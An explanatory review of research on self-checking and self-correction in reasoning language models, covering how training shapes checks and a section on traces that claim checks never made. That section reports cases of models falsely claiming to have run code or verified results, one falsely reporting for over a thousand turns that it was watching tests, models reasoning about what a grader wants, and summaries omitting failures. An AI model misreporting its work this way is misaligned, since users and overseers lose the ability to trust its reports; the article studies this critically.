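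| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 → 40.6 | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 → 10.2 | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1 → 61.1 | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2 → 40.0 | 22% | 37% |

On crosswords, the model lost 62% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose slightly because over 90% of its first answers were wrong. On mathematics, Llama lost 36,439 right answers and corrected only 27,106 wrong ones. Only Qwen2.5-7B was clearly more likely to change wrong answers than right ones. These results do not fit the abstract's claim that triggering a shift when the model is uncertain "reliably improves accuracy", if that claim is read as a general rule for second passes.

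The main text does not report a control in which the model makes a second pass without the added sentences. The appendix compares three other wordings, but each of them also suggests that the first attempt was wrong, as in "Wait, something is not right". That comparison can show whether the wording matters, but not whether the model needs to be told to reconsider.

Chance alone can't explain the smallest model's gain on mathematics. A fresh attempt under the same conditions would, on average, fix as many answers as it lost, but the second pass fixed more than twice as many as it lost. The gain could still have come from something other than finding errors. If the model could build on its first pass, it may have finished work that the 750-token limit had cut off. The phrase "Let's think this through step by step" may also have helped by itself, since similar phrases improve the answers of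 models that don't reason at length by default.

### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that the question immediately gives the model a rough guess at the answer. If careful reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict sets off more reflection, even when the reasoning is right. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 counts the letter r in "strawberry". Its immediate guess is two and its reasoning correctly gives three, but it then spends far more text doubting the result than it used to reach it.

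To find the model's immediate guess, the researchers forced it to answer before any reasoning, 64 times per question. They measured how far these guesses were from the answer it gave after reasoning, using the average difference for numerical answers and the share of guesses that disagreed for multiple-choice questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024. In every case, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses conflicted more with the later answer.

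Difficulty could again explain the result, because a model's guesses are likely to be worse on harder questions. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about equally long to reach their first answer whether the conflict was large or small. This supports their case, but the length of a first attempt is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a question can be short to work through and still easy to get wrong.

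The two interventions provide stronger evidence. The first deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the 14-billion-parameter model stated an answer in its trace, then let the model continue from its own reasoning. The table shows how much this shortened the text after the first answer.

| Questions | Reduction in text after the first answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 31% | 93.8 → 93.2 |
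| Letter counting, Chinese | 36% | 73.4 → 72.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 33% | 27.2 → 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 54% | 63.3 → 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 34% | 36.7 → 46.7 |

The AIME gains amount to one and three problems out of 30. The researchers found that the improvements on harder tasks came mostly from traces that had previously got stuck repeating the same text. A model in such a loop can lose a correct answer without changing it, because it never gives a final answer.

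However, deleting the question removes the first guess and also prevents the model from rereading the question to check that it understood it. Having less to check might be enough to make the model stop sooner. The experiment shows that access to the question prolongs the trace, but not that a conflicting guess is the cause.

The second intervention changed the model's guess but left the question in place. The researchers took 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses agreed well with its reasoning, and fine-tuned it on 50 differently worded statements of a wrong answer to each question. They also took 500 questions on which the guesses and the reasoning conflicted strongly, and fine-tuned the model on statements of the right answers. As controls, they trained it on similar statements about other questions.

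| Questions | Training | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small conflict | Control | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Small conflict | Wrong answers | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Large conflict | Control | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Large conflict | Right answers | 412.1 | 76.6% |

Learning wrong answers made the responses 28% longer, and learning right ones made them 31% shorter. Each pair of rows uses the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain these differences. This is good evidence that a conflicting guess causes extra reflection, at least for one model and one simple task.

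Learning wrong answers lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, but this effect is harder to interpret. In some of the new errors, the model may have counted correctly and then abandoned the count because it disagreed with what the model had learned. The model may also have repeated a learned wrong answer from the start. The paper does not separate these cases, though recording the first answer in each trace would make that possible.

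### Does switching cause failure, or is it a sign of difficulty?

Problem difficulty only partly explains why longer responses are less reliable. Wang and colleagues also tested generating several responses to each AIME 2024 problem and keeping the shortest. With 16 responses, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 61.3% to 77.5%, compared with 68.9% for a majority vote. Because all 16 responses address the same problem, difficulty cannot explain why the longer ones are less reliable.

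But selecting the shortest response does not change its content. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it runs into contradictions and tries other approaches. Kou and colleagues' finding that "wait" is more common after errors supports this explanation. Some of the longest responses may also have reached the token limit before giving an answer.

The effect of the switching penalty gives a rough idea of how much harm switching does. Across the five comparisons, the penalty removed about 4% to 9% of the wrong answers. It more than halved the switching words in three of those comparisons, so it should have removed many more wrong answers if most of them came from leaving a good line of reasoning too early. The estimate is rough because the penalty also discourages useful switches, and a model that stays with a good idea may still be unable to finish it. Even so, the results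 suggest that most switching in wrong responses is a sign that the model is struggling, and that only a small part of it causes the failure.

A more direct test would start with wrong responses that contain a thought rated as correct. Researchers would cut each response at the end of that thought and have the same model continue it many times, using software to block it from switching to another line of reasoning in half of the continuations. If the model reached the right answer more often when it could not switch, then switching had made it miss an answer it could find. The researchers would also have to include thoughts rated as incorrect, to measure how often the block keeps a model on a bad line of reasoning.

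## How training produces checks, and whether it can make them work

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can make a model write more checks even if none of them changes an answer. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and gets 8 right. By the advantage formula in the first section, each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If "let me double-check" appears in 6 right attempts and 2 wrong ones, the advantages of those attempts add up to +4, so the update makes the phrase more likely.

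The phrase could appear more often in right attempts without having helped. A model usually writes it after reaching an answer, and an attempt that gets lost in the algebra may never reach one. Let q be the share of attempts that contain the phrase, a₁ their accuracy, a₀ the accuracy of the other attempts, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage that the phrase collects per attempt is then

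push on the phrase = q(1 − q)(a₁ − a₀) ÷ σ

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.25 per attempt, or 4 over 16 attempts. The formula depends on the difference in accuracy, whatever its cause. If the two groups are equally accurate, the push averages zero, so training does not discourage idle text unless the reward penalizes length or a token limit cuts attempts off. A phrase that mostly follows mistakes may become rarer, unless the model corrects enough of those mistakes.

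The usual version of the update, set out in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also weakens the penalty on long, wrong attempts full of useless checking. It averages an attempt's effect over its tokens, so a wrong attempt of 4,000 tokens lowers the probability of each of its tokens only a quarter as much as one of 1,000 tokens.

### The "aha moment" and the origin of "wait"

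DeepSeek claimed that R1-Zero began to reconsider its own work during training without being shown how, and called this an "aha moment". R1-Zero was trained with what *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls zero RL, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. A base model has learned to continue text but has had no further training as a chatbot or reasoner.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the claim on DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in a fair number of its answers to 500 MATH questions, which were given in R1-Zero's prompt format. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often on the same questions, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Reinforcement learning had therefore made an existing behavior more frequent. The comparison doesn't show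 whether R1-Zero's checks were better than the base model's, since a model can write the same words whether or not the check that follows tests anything.

Kou and colleagues traced "wait" through the training of many open-weight models. The table gives some of their results.

| Model and training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero RL | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
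| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero RL | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning on R1's traces | 35.8 → 89.5 | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B, later stage of pretraining | 0.1 → 35.7 | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero RL | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero RL | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

The word stayed rare in 17 of 18 zero RL runs on base models that hardly used it, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. Some of that gain probably came from learning the answer format, since at least one base model scored low because of its prompt. OLMo-3 picked up the word late in pretraining, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its use.

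Rewarding the final answer can remove decorative text as well as add it, depending on the details of the training. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of reinforcement learning, "wait" became slightly less common. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in about three million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared under a much higher token limit, so the limit was not the cause.

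Some of the extra text in OLMo-3 seems to respond to errors. In the test with inserted errors, reinforcement learning raised the rate of "wait" from 47.1% to 73.7% after an error, but only from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct steps. In a blind audit of 60 sentences, human experts found that real revisions rose from 1.3% of sentences to 15.9%, after weighting. But "wait" became a weaker sign of a full check. Sentences that opened with it shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1, and "wait, wait" became nearly twice as common.

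Kou and colleagues cite *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) among the papers that found reflective behaviour in base models. Gandhi and colleagues argue that habits such as verification and backtracking help a model improve under reinforcement learning. The 17 runs without "wait" are weak evidence against this, because a model can verify or backtrack without writing the word. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted R1's conversational tone.

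### Why examples of correction are not enough

If rewarding the final answer trains checking only by accident, an obvious alternative is to show the model examples of successful correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash before developing their own method, SCoRe. The model solved each MATH problem, then received a second prompt saying that there might be an error and asking it to correct any error.

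They built fine-tuning data in two ways. For the first, called STaR, they collected the model's own two-attempt conversations and kept those in which a wrong answer became right. For the second, they paired wrong solutions with right ones to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table gives percentages, with the repair and break rates calculated from the paper's counts.

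| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 10 | 30 |
| STaR, corrections only | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12 | 35 |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 6 | 4 |
| Pairs, corrections only | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Pairs, with right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 15 | 2 |

When STaR's training data contained only corrections, the model learned to change its answers but not when to change them. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged fixed this by making the model rarely change an answer. In the fifth row, the second attempt never turned a wrong answer right or a right one wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

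They found that the training also failed because the model learned to fix mistakes it no longer made. As fine-tuning on pairs went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. The programming results show the same gap. After fine-tuning on pairs, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

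Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts avoids the mismatch, because the model always practises on its current mistakes. It does not prevent collapse, because a model can earn full reward on the training problems either by correcting a bad first answer or by giving a good first answer and repeating it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second answer in the ordinary way, both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen.

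### How SCoRe rewards improvement

SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second answer, and a strong penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to earn its reward by changing them. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

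Each score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the total reward is 3 for wrong then right, 2 for right both times, 0 for wrong both times and −1 for right then wrong. In principle, the model could earn the most by deliberately getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus.

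SCoRe changed the effect of a review from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from right answers that the model no longer spoiled and only 1.2 from extra repairs. The repair rate did rise, but from about 23 repairs to 29 among the 500 test problems, which could be chance. (The paper says that the proportion of right answers changed fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, but those are shares of all problems. The break rate fell from 30% to 2%.)

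On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the benefit came more from repairs. The repair rate rose from 17% to 32% and the break rate fell from 9% to 6%, so a review raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

Kumar and colleagues also compared reviewing solutions with generating more of them, a comparison that many studies of self-correction leave out. With 32 independent solutions per MATH problem, majority voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, reviewing each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points, so for this model a review raised accuracy more than another independent attempt did.

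A review raised accuracy by 2.2 points without stage-one training and by 2.6 points without the bonus, roughly half the gain with both. The model trained only on single answers gave the most accurate first answers, at 61.8%, but a review then lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Each of these changes amounts to about ten problems, so their exact sizes are uncertain. The drop still suggests that getting better at solving problems is not enough to make a model good at reviewing its solutions.

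### Making the verdict decide what happens next

SCoRe relies on a second prompt to start the review. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, instead train models to alternate between solving and verifying within one answer. The model has to try again if a verification ends in "incorrect", and the answer is final if it ends in "correct".

The first stage is fine-tuning on 3,000 to 5,000 traces, each with one to four solutions. The wrong solutions come from the model's own attempts, and harder problems get more of them. To keep the model from learning to make these mistakes, the researchers train it only on the verifications and the last, correct solution. The verifications check a solution without solving the problem again.

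The second stage is reinforcement learning, in two versions. In the outcome version, the whole response earns +1 if its last solution is right and −1 otherwise. In the process version, each solution earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each verification is scored the same way on its verdict. The process version therefore penalizes a verification that rejects a right solution, even if the model tries again and ends with the right answer.

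| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Average of seven sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning on long traces from another model | 80.2 | 58.4 |
| *S²R* fine-tuning | 81.6 | 59.3 |
| *S²R* fine-tuning, then process rewards | 83.4 | 62.0 |
| *S²R* fine-tuning, then outcome rewards | 84.4 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary long traces achieved nearly as large a gain as the jump from 51.0% to 81.6%. Most of that jump probably came from the model learning to write out a full solution in a usable form rather than to correct itself. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the other model's traces gave a higher average score than *S²R* fine-tuning, 39.5% to 36.7%.

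The reinforcement learning stage gives better evidence about the checks themselves. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Ma and colleagues report that training with either process or outcome rewards raised verification accuracy and the repair rate, and lowered the break rate. Process rewards improved verification accuracy more, while outcome rewards consistently raised the share of wrong answers the model caught.

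Rewarding the final answer improved the checks here, although in ordinary traces it often leaves them with no effect. The format probably explains the difference. Approving a wrong answer ends the attempt and loses the reward, while rejecting it gives the model another try, so the verdict directly affects the score. In an ordinary trace, a model can write "yes, that's correct" and carry on regardless. Ma and colleagues measured length in attempts per problem, and the trained models made more attempts on harder problems.

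### Putting mistakes into the pretraining data

Tsui blamed the blind spot on training text that seldom includes a mistake followed by its correction. In part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding such examples. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before knowing the ones it depends on.

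At the start of each solution step, the researchers inserted such a mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker that means "go back" and then the right step. Even at a probability of 50%, accuracy on the hardest problems in one test set rose from 78% to 94%. The control model was trained on the same number of tokens but without mistakes, so its training data covered more problems. The models trained with mistakes seldom reproduced them. When the insertion rate in training was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, and their correct solutions contained hardly any unnecessary steps.

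Adding error detection to a model was much easier than adding error correction. In models trained only on correct solutions, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate, though that figure covers mostly easy cases. When the model had just made a mistake, the probe detected it about 60% of the time. Making the model redo the steps the probe flagged raised accuracy on the hardest problems only from 78% to 80%.

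Correction was also hard to add after pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on data without mistakes, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. Average accuracy was between 85% and 93%, depending on the settings, compared with 92% before. Full fine-tuning on as many tokens as the original pretraining reached 97%. They conclude that developers should include mistakes and corrections in the pretraining data.

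The evidence does not fully support that advice. The problems contain one main kind of mistake, and the marker always follows it immediately, whereas a real misconception may go unnoticed for pages. Tsui's experiment, in which training on about 5,000 reasoning traces greatly reduced a Llama model's blind spot, also suggests that later training can work on a model first trained on ordinary text. Ye and colleagues found an easily made substitute for realistic mistakes: inserting a step from later in the same solution, as if the model had skipped ahead, worked nearly as well.

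### Rewarding an accurate verdict

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each model, rewarding one only for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions in each batch were wrong, so approving everything earned no more reward than guessing. The table compares the two copies after 1,000 training steps, with verification accuracy measured on another model's solutions.

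| Model | Trained to | Accuracy on six sets (%) | Tokens per answer | Verification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Judge | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Judge | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used 24% to 74% fewer tokens. Training to solve improved verification less consistently. It left the smallest model's verification accuracy almost unchanged from 45.6% and lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's from 59.8%. But it raised the largest model's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to judge did, an exception missing from the paper's general conclusion.

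Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to fewer "fake" checks. Another possible explanation is that training on solving made answers longer while training on judging didn't change their length. The shorter answers came with lower scores on some hard problems. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after learning to judge and 18.1% after learning to solve.

To test correction, the researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions to 1,545 problems, with mistakes inserted. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer considerably more often than the copy trained to solve, which did little better than the untrained model. This suggests the judging copy was better at repairing mistakes, but the mistakes were artificial, and the test can't measure how often the model would abandon correct work. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave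 the highest average accuracy for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

The problem is more pressing for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same answer tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They had trained that verifier on proofs that human experts scored 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed).

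A verifier rewarded only for its scores can give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Adding this judgment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its reports, as rated by the second checker, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

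They then trained the proof-writing model with a reward for both its proof and its assessment of that proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |claimed score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score. Suppose that the assessment always gets full marks for quality:

| Verifier's score | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
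| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The model receives the highest reward for a given proof by reporting its true score. Reporting a fatal flaw brings a reward of 0.24 and fixing it brings 1, so the model does best to find and repair problems before it finishes. But the reward does not favour expressing doubt. If the model assigns a proof a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, claiming a score of 1 brings an average of 0.144 from the assessment, while claiming 0.5 brings 0.12.

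On shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof scores rose substantially as the model revised its own proofs up to seven times. The proofs it rated highest were also better than average. The trained verifier gave those scores, so some of the gain could come from learning what this verifier accepts. In a more independent test, human experts found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, after a search that started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. These tests measure proof quality, but they do not distinguish revisions that fixed a proof from those that broke one, or compare trace length with and without the new reward.

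### Is correction learned from an answer key intrinsic?

All these methods except Ye and colleagues' use judgments of right and wrong during training, and Ye and colleagues' data contain corrections that a program ensures are right. Kamoi and colleagues count such training as external information. The resulting corrections are still intrinsic by the definition in the first section, because the model has no outside sign of an error while answering.

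An answer key used in training shows which of the model's past answers were wrong, but it does not contain the answer to a new problem. When a model trained with SCoRe reviews its solution to a test problem, it has no key, and the second prompt is the same whether the solution is right or wrong. On HumanEval, it also cannot run the test cases.

A stronger objection to these methods is that training may teach a general habit, such as leaving answers alone, which raises accuracy without any ability to find errors. A model that merely changed fewer answers at random would have lower repair and break rates. After SCoRe, the break rate on MATH fell from 30% to 2% while the repair rate did not fall, so the model had become much better at telling which answers to change. After fine-tuning on pairs with right answers kept, both rates fell to zero, as would be expected if the model had learned only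 to leave answers alone.

The need for answer keys still limits where developers can use this training, and most of these results come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark. DeepSeekMath-V2 partly removes this need. Experts scored the first proofs, but in the last two rounds of training, the verifier's repeated reports and checks of those reports replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues found that these automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments. A proof containing an error that the verifier consistently misses would still count as correct in the next round of training.

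## When a trace claims a check that was not made

Most training rewards only the final answer, so a model is not penalized for writing that it verified a result when it did not. This false claim is easy to confuse with a check that was made but achieved nothing. The table separates four cases, using invented examples.

| Case | Example | Did a check take place? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant check | "17 × 24 = 408. Check: 340 + 68 = 408." | Yes, but it only repeats a correct addition |
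| Check too weak to find the error | "17 × 24 = 398. Check: 7 × 4 ends in 8, and so does 398." | Yes, but the right answer also ends in 8 |
| Claimed check with no computation in the trace | "1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. I verified this numerically to six decimals." | The text does not settle it |
| False report to the user | The model reviews nothing, then tells the user "I double-checked this result." | No |

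In the first two cases, the text describes what the model did. A redundant check mainly wastes time and money. Anthropic seems to have seen this in Claude Opus 5, since Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "unproductive self-verification" among the weaknesses the company reported.

The third case is hard to prove from the text alone, because a model can calculate something without writing it down, as Bertolazzi and colleagues' small models did with their sums. Li and colleagues put 5.2% of their mismatches between internal and written answers in a category they call silent error correction, where the two disagree for a while and then agree again without any visible correction. Unwritten calculation could explain that pattern, but so could other causes, such as the right answer appearing in the text before the model settles on it.

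The size of a claimed computation helps show whether it was done. A model could plausibly check a last digit without writing anything down. But after N terms, the series in the table falls short of π²/6 by about 1/N, so it takes about two million terms for the sum to agree to six decimals. No model adds that many silently between two sentences. It could have used a shortcut formula or recalled the decimals of π²/6, but recalling the expected value is not a numerical check.

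Claims about tool use are much easier to test. If a model writes "I ran the test suite", the software that runs its tools should have a record of the call. If the log is complete and has no such call, the claim is false. A logged call shows only that something ran, so a reader still has to find out whether it tested the claim in question.

### Documented cases

In April 2025, the research laboratory Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In some conversations, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When one user asked for a prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have tested it with a program. The user pointed out that the number was not prime, and o3 blamed a copying mistake.

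Transluce suggested several causes, including training that rewards right answers, which does little to encourage a model to admit that it cannot do something. Another is that the model loses its earlier reasoning traces during a conversation, so when a user asks how it got a result, it has to answer without a record of what it did. Transluce went looking for this behaviour, partly by using another model to steer conversations towards it, so the study does not show how often ordinary users would meet it. Because OpenAI hides o3's reasoning traces, the study examined only what o3 told users.

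Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release tests of the model, shows part of the trace in one case. Documentation named Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that had written a set of transcripts, but a researcher doubted this and wanted to know which model it was. Claude sent a second copy of itself to investigate. The copy could not settle the question from the run's records and offered Opus 4.7 as a guess, with a caveat.

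In its trace, Claude then wrote that it would "spot-verify the two load-bearing facts myself", one of which was whether the run matched the transcripts. But it checked only side issues, such as what a codename stood for. It told the researcher that Opus 4.7 had written the transcripts and added "I verified this myself". A colleague later confirmed that Haiku 4.5 had written them.

This case doesn't fit neatly into the table. Claude ran some checks after promising to verify, and a reader of the tool calls would have seen them. But they were too weak to find the error, and Claude's report to the user was false about the one fact that mattered.

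In another session, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix any automated tests that failed. Claude repeatedly reported that it was "babysitting" them, but at times it had never started the program that was supposed to watch, and at other times the program had stopped. Once the program was running but reading the wrong source, so it missed failures. Claude wrote itself a rule about this after the second correction and then broke it several times. More than 1,400 turns after the first false report, the user asked whether it was really babysitting, and Claude answered "Honestly — no."

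Anthropic selected these examples from problems its staff flagged in about 5,600 sessions, so they don't show how often such problems occur. The card also reports results from several short tests of related behaviour.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for code to be run or a file to be read, but there is no tool for it | Inventing the tool's output | Best of the models tested |
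| The user quotes a colleague's slightly wrong command, and tools to test it are available | Confirming that the command is right | Close to a perfect score |
| Some of the data are faulty, and the existing code handles them badly | Reporting the resulting number anyway | No failures |
| The user asks for a summary of coding work that partly failed | Leaving out the failure | 3.7% of summaries |

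The first two tests come closest to counting checks that a model claims but does not make. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic card, gives scores for what seems to be the same missing-tool test. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing output on 84.8% of the prompts and Opus 4.6 on 26.0%. But Anthropic built the test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had already invented output, so that model was bound to do badly. If the test is the same, Opus 4.6's score also shows that the behaviour varies between runs, because it had previously invented output on all of these prompts.

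The last test in the table measures omissions, not false claims of checking. Each model summarized a record of unsuccessful work, with failing tests or missing features. Mythos Preview left out the important problems 27.6% of the time. Anthropic calls the improvement to 3.7% fivefold, but 27.6% is about 7.5 times 3.7%. Digital Applied (2026) reports from a later card that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the test stayed the same, the newest models do far better on it than those of early 2026 and hardly differ from one another.

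These low rates are encouraging, but they probably understate the problem in long sessions. Anthropic describes the tests as simple and short, and expects failures mostly in long work. The babysitting session supports this, since the model that scored well on the short tests made its false reports over a conversation of more than 2,700 turns. Also, the models in the summary test described work that the experimenters had supplied, which may be easier than reporting their own failures.

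Counts of checks in ordinary traces do not show how often a model claims a check it did not make. The labelling prompt in *Self-Verification Dilemma* includes any sentence that "performs or initiates" a check, so "let me verify this" counts even if no verification follows. To measure unperformed checks, researchers would have to label the announcement and the work separately. For agents that use tools, researchers could collect every statement that a test passed and look for the matching call in the log, without having to judge what happened inside the model.

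### Is a false report in a trace dishonest?

On one view, a trace asserts nothing, because asserting something means presenting it as true to an audience, and a trace has no audience. It is working text, like notes on scrap paper, that helps the model reach an answer. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraints on the content of R1-Zero's reasoning. On this view, "I verified this numerically" is a series of words that training made likely, and a reader who takes it as testimony has misunderstood what kind of text it is.

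The other view is based on how people use traces. Users who see a trace accept more of the model's answers, monitoring systems scan traces for errors and misconduct, and Anthropic lists checking intermediate results among the things its customers pay for. If developers show people a trace and expect them to rely on it, false statements in it mislead them, whatever its original purpose.

The disagreement doesn't affect the last case in the table. A final answer is addressed to the user, so "I double-checked this result" is an assertion on either view. The disagreement also doesn't settle whether monitors can rely on traces. The first view is right that an untrue line in a trace need not be a lie, but the line can still mislead a monitor, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too high misleads anyone who uses it.

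Falsehood, misleading form and intent to deceive each require different evidence, so it helps to keep them apart. A report is false if the check it describes did not take place. A log can establish this if the claimed check was a tool call, but it is often impossible to tell if the claimed check was arithmetic that the trace does not write out.

A trace can also mislead without containing a false sentence. "Let me double-check. Yes, 398" implies that a check took place without stating it. Six repetitions of the same correct sum can look like six pieces of evidence. Even if the model did check the last digit of 398, "I checked the last digit" suggests more support than that check can give.

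Showing intent requires much more evidence. In a November 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic treats lying as stating something that the model believes to be false. By that standard, a false claim of verification is a lie only if the model somehow represents that it did not verify the result. The transcript case looks more like overstatement than a plan to deceive, since the model announces a check in the trace and then does some checking. In the babysitting case, Claude explained that it had been treating the start of a program as proof that the program was running. That sounds plausible, but Claude produced the explanation after the fact, so it needs support just as the original claim did.

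The Opus 4.8 card contains some evidence of a possible motive. Early in training, versions of the model wrote in their traces about what an unseen grader would probably look for, even on tasks that did not mention grading. Anthropic finds this concerning because it suggests that the model puts looking successful ahead of succeeding. However, the published excerpts show the model choosing how to do a task, not inventing a check, and Anthropic found no clear cases of such reasoning in the finished model.

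### Why a trace need not be a cooperative report

Boppana and colleagues explain the unreliability of traces without assuming intent. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people understand one another by assuming that speakers cooperate. A cooperative speaker says what is true and supported (Grice's maxim of quality), keeps to the point (relation), gives as much information as the listener needs (quantity), and is clear (manner). They argue that a monitor reading a trace is at best a cooperative listener, but a reasoning model is not a cooperative speaker, because its training mostly rewards the outcome rather than the communication.

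Boppana and colleagues argue that that reward favours the maxims of relation and quality, because irrelevant or false steps tend to lead to wrong answers. It does little for quantity and manner. This would explain why traces mostly stay on topic and avoid blatant falsehood, but run far too long and do not mention that the model settled on its answer early. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation works less well for traces that justify an answer the model reached for other reasons.

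Unperformed checks are another difficulty for the argument, because they violate quality, the maxim that the reward is supposed to protect. If a trace contains the error 17 × 4 = 58, the next line uses 58 and the answer comes out wrong, so training discourages the mistake. If it contains "I verified this numerically" after a correct result, no later line depends on the statement, so the answer is the same whether or not the check was made. Outcome rewards therefore probably discourage false statements about the problem much more than false statements about what the model has done. This extension of the argument fits the documented cases, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Researchers could compare how often the two kinds of statement are false in the same traces.

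### What a stated check is worth to a monitor

A stated check is evidence for an answer only if the model states it more often when the answer is right. By Bayes' rule,

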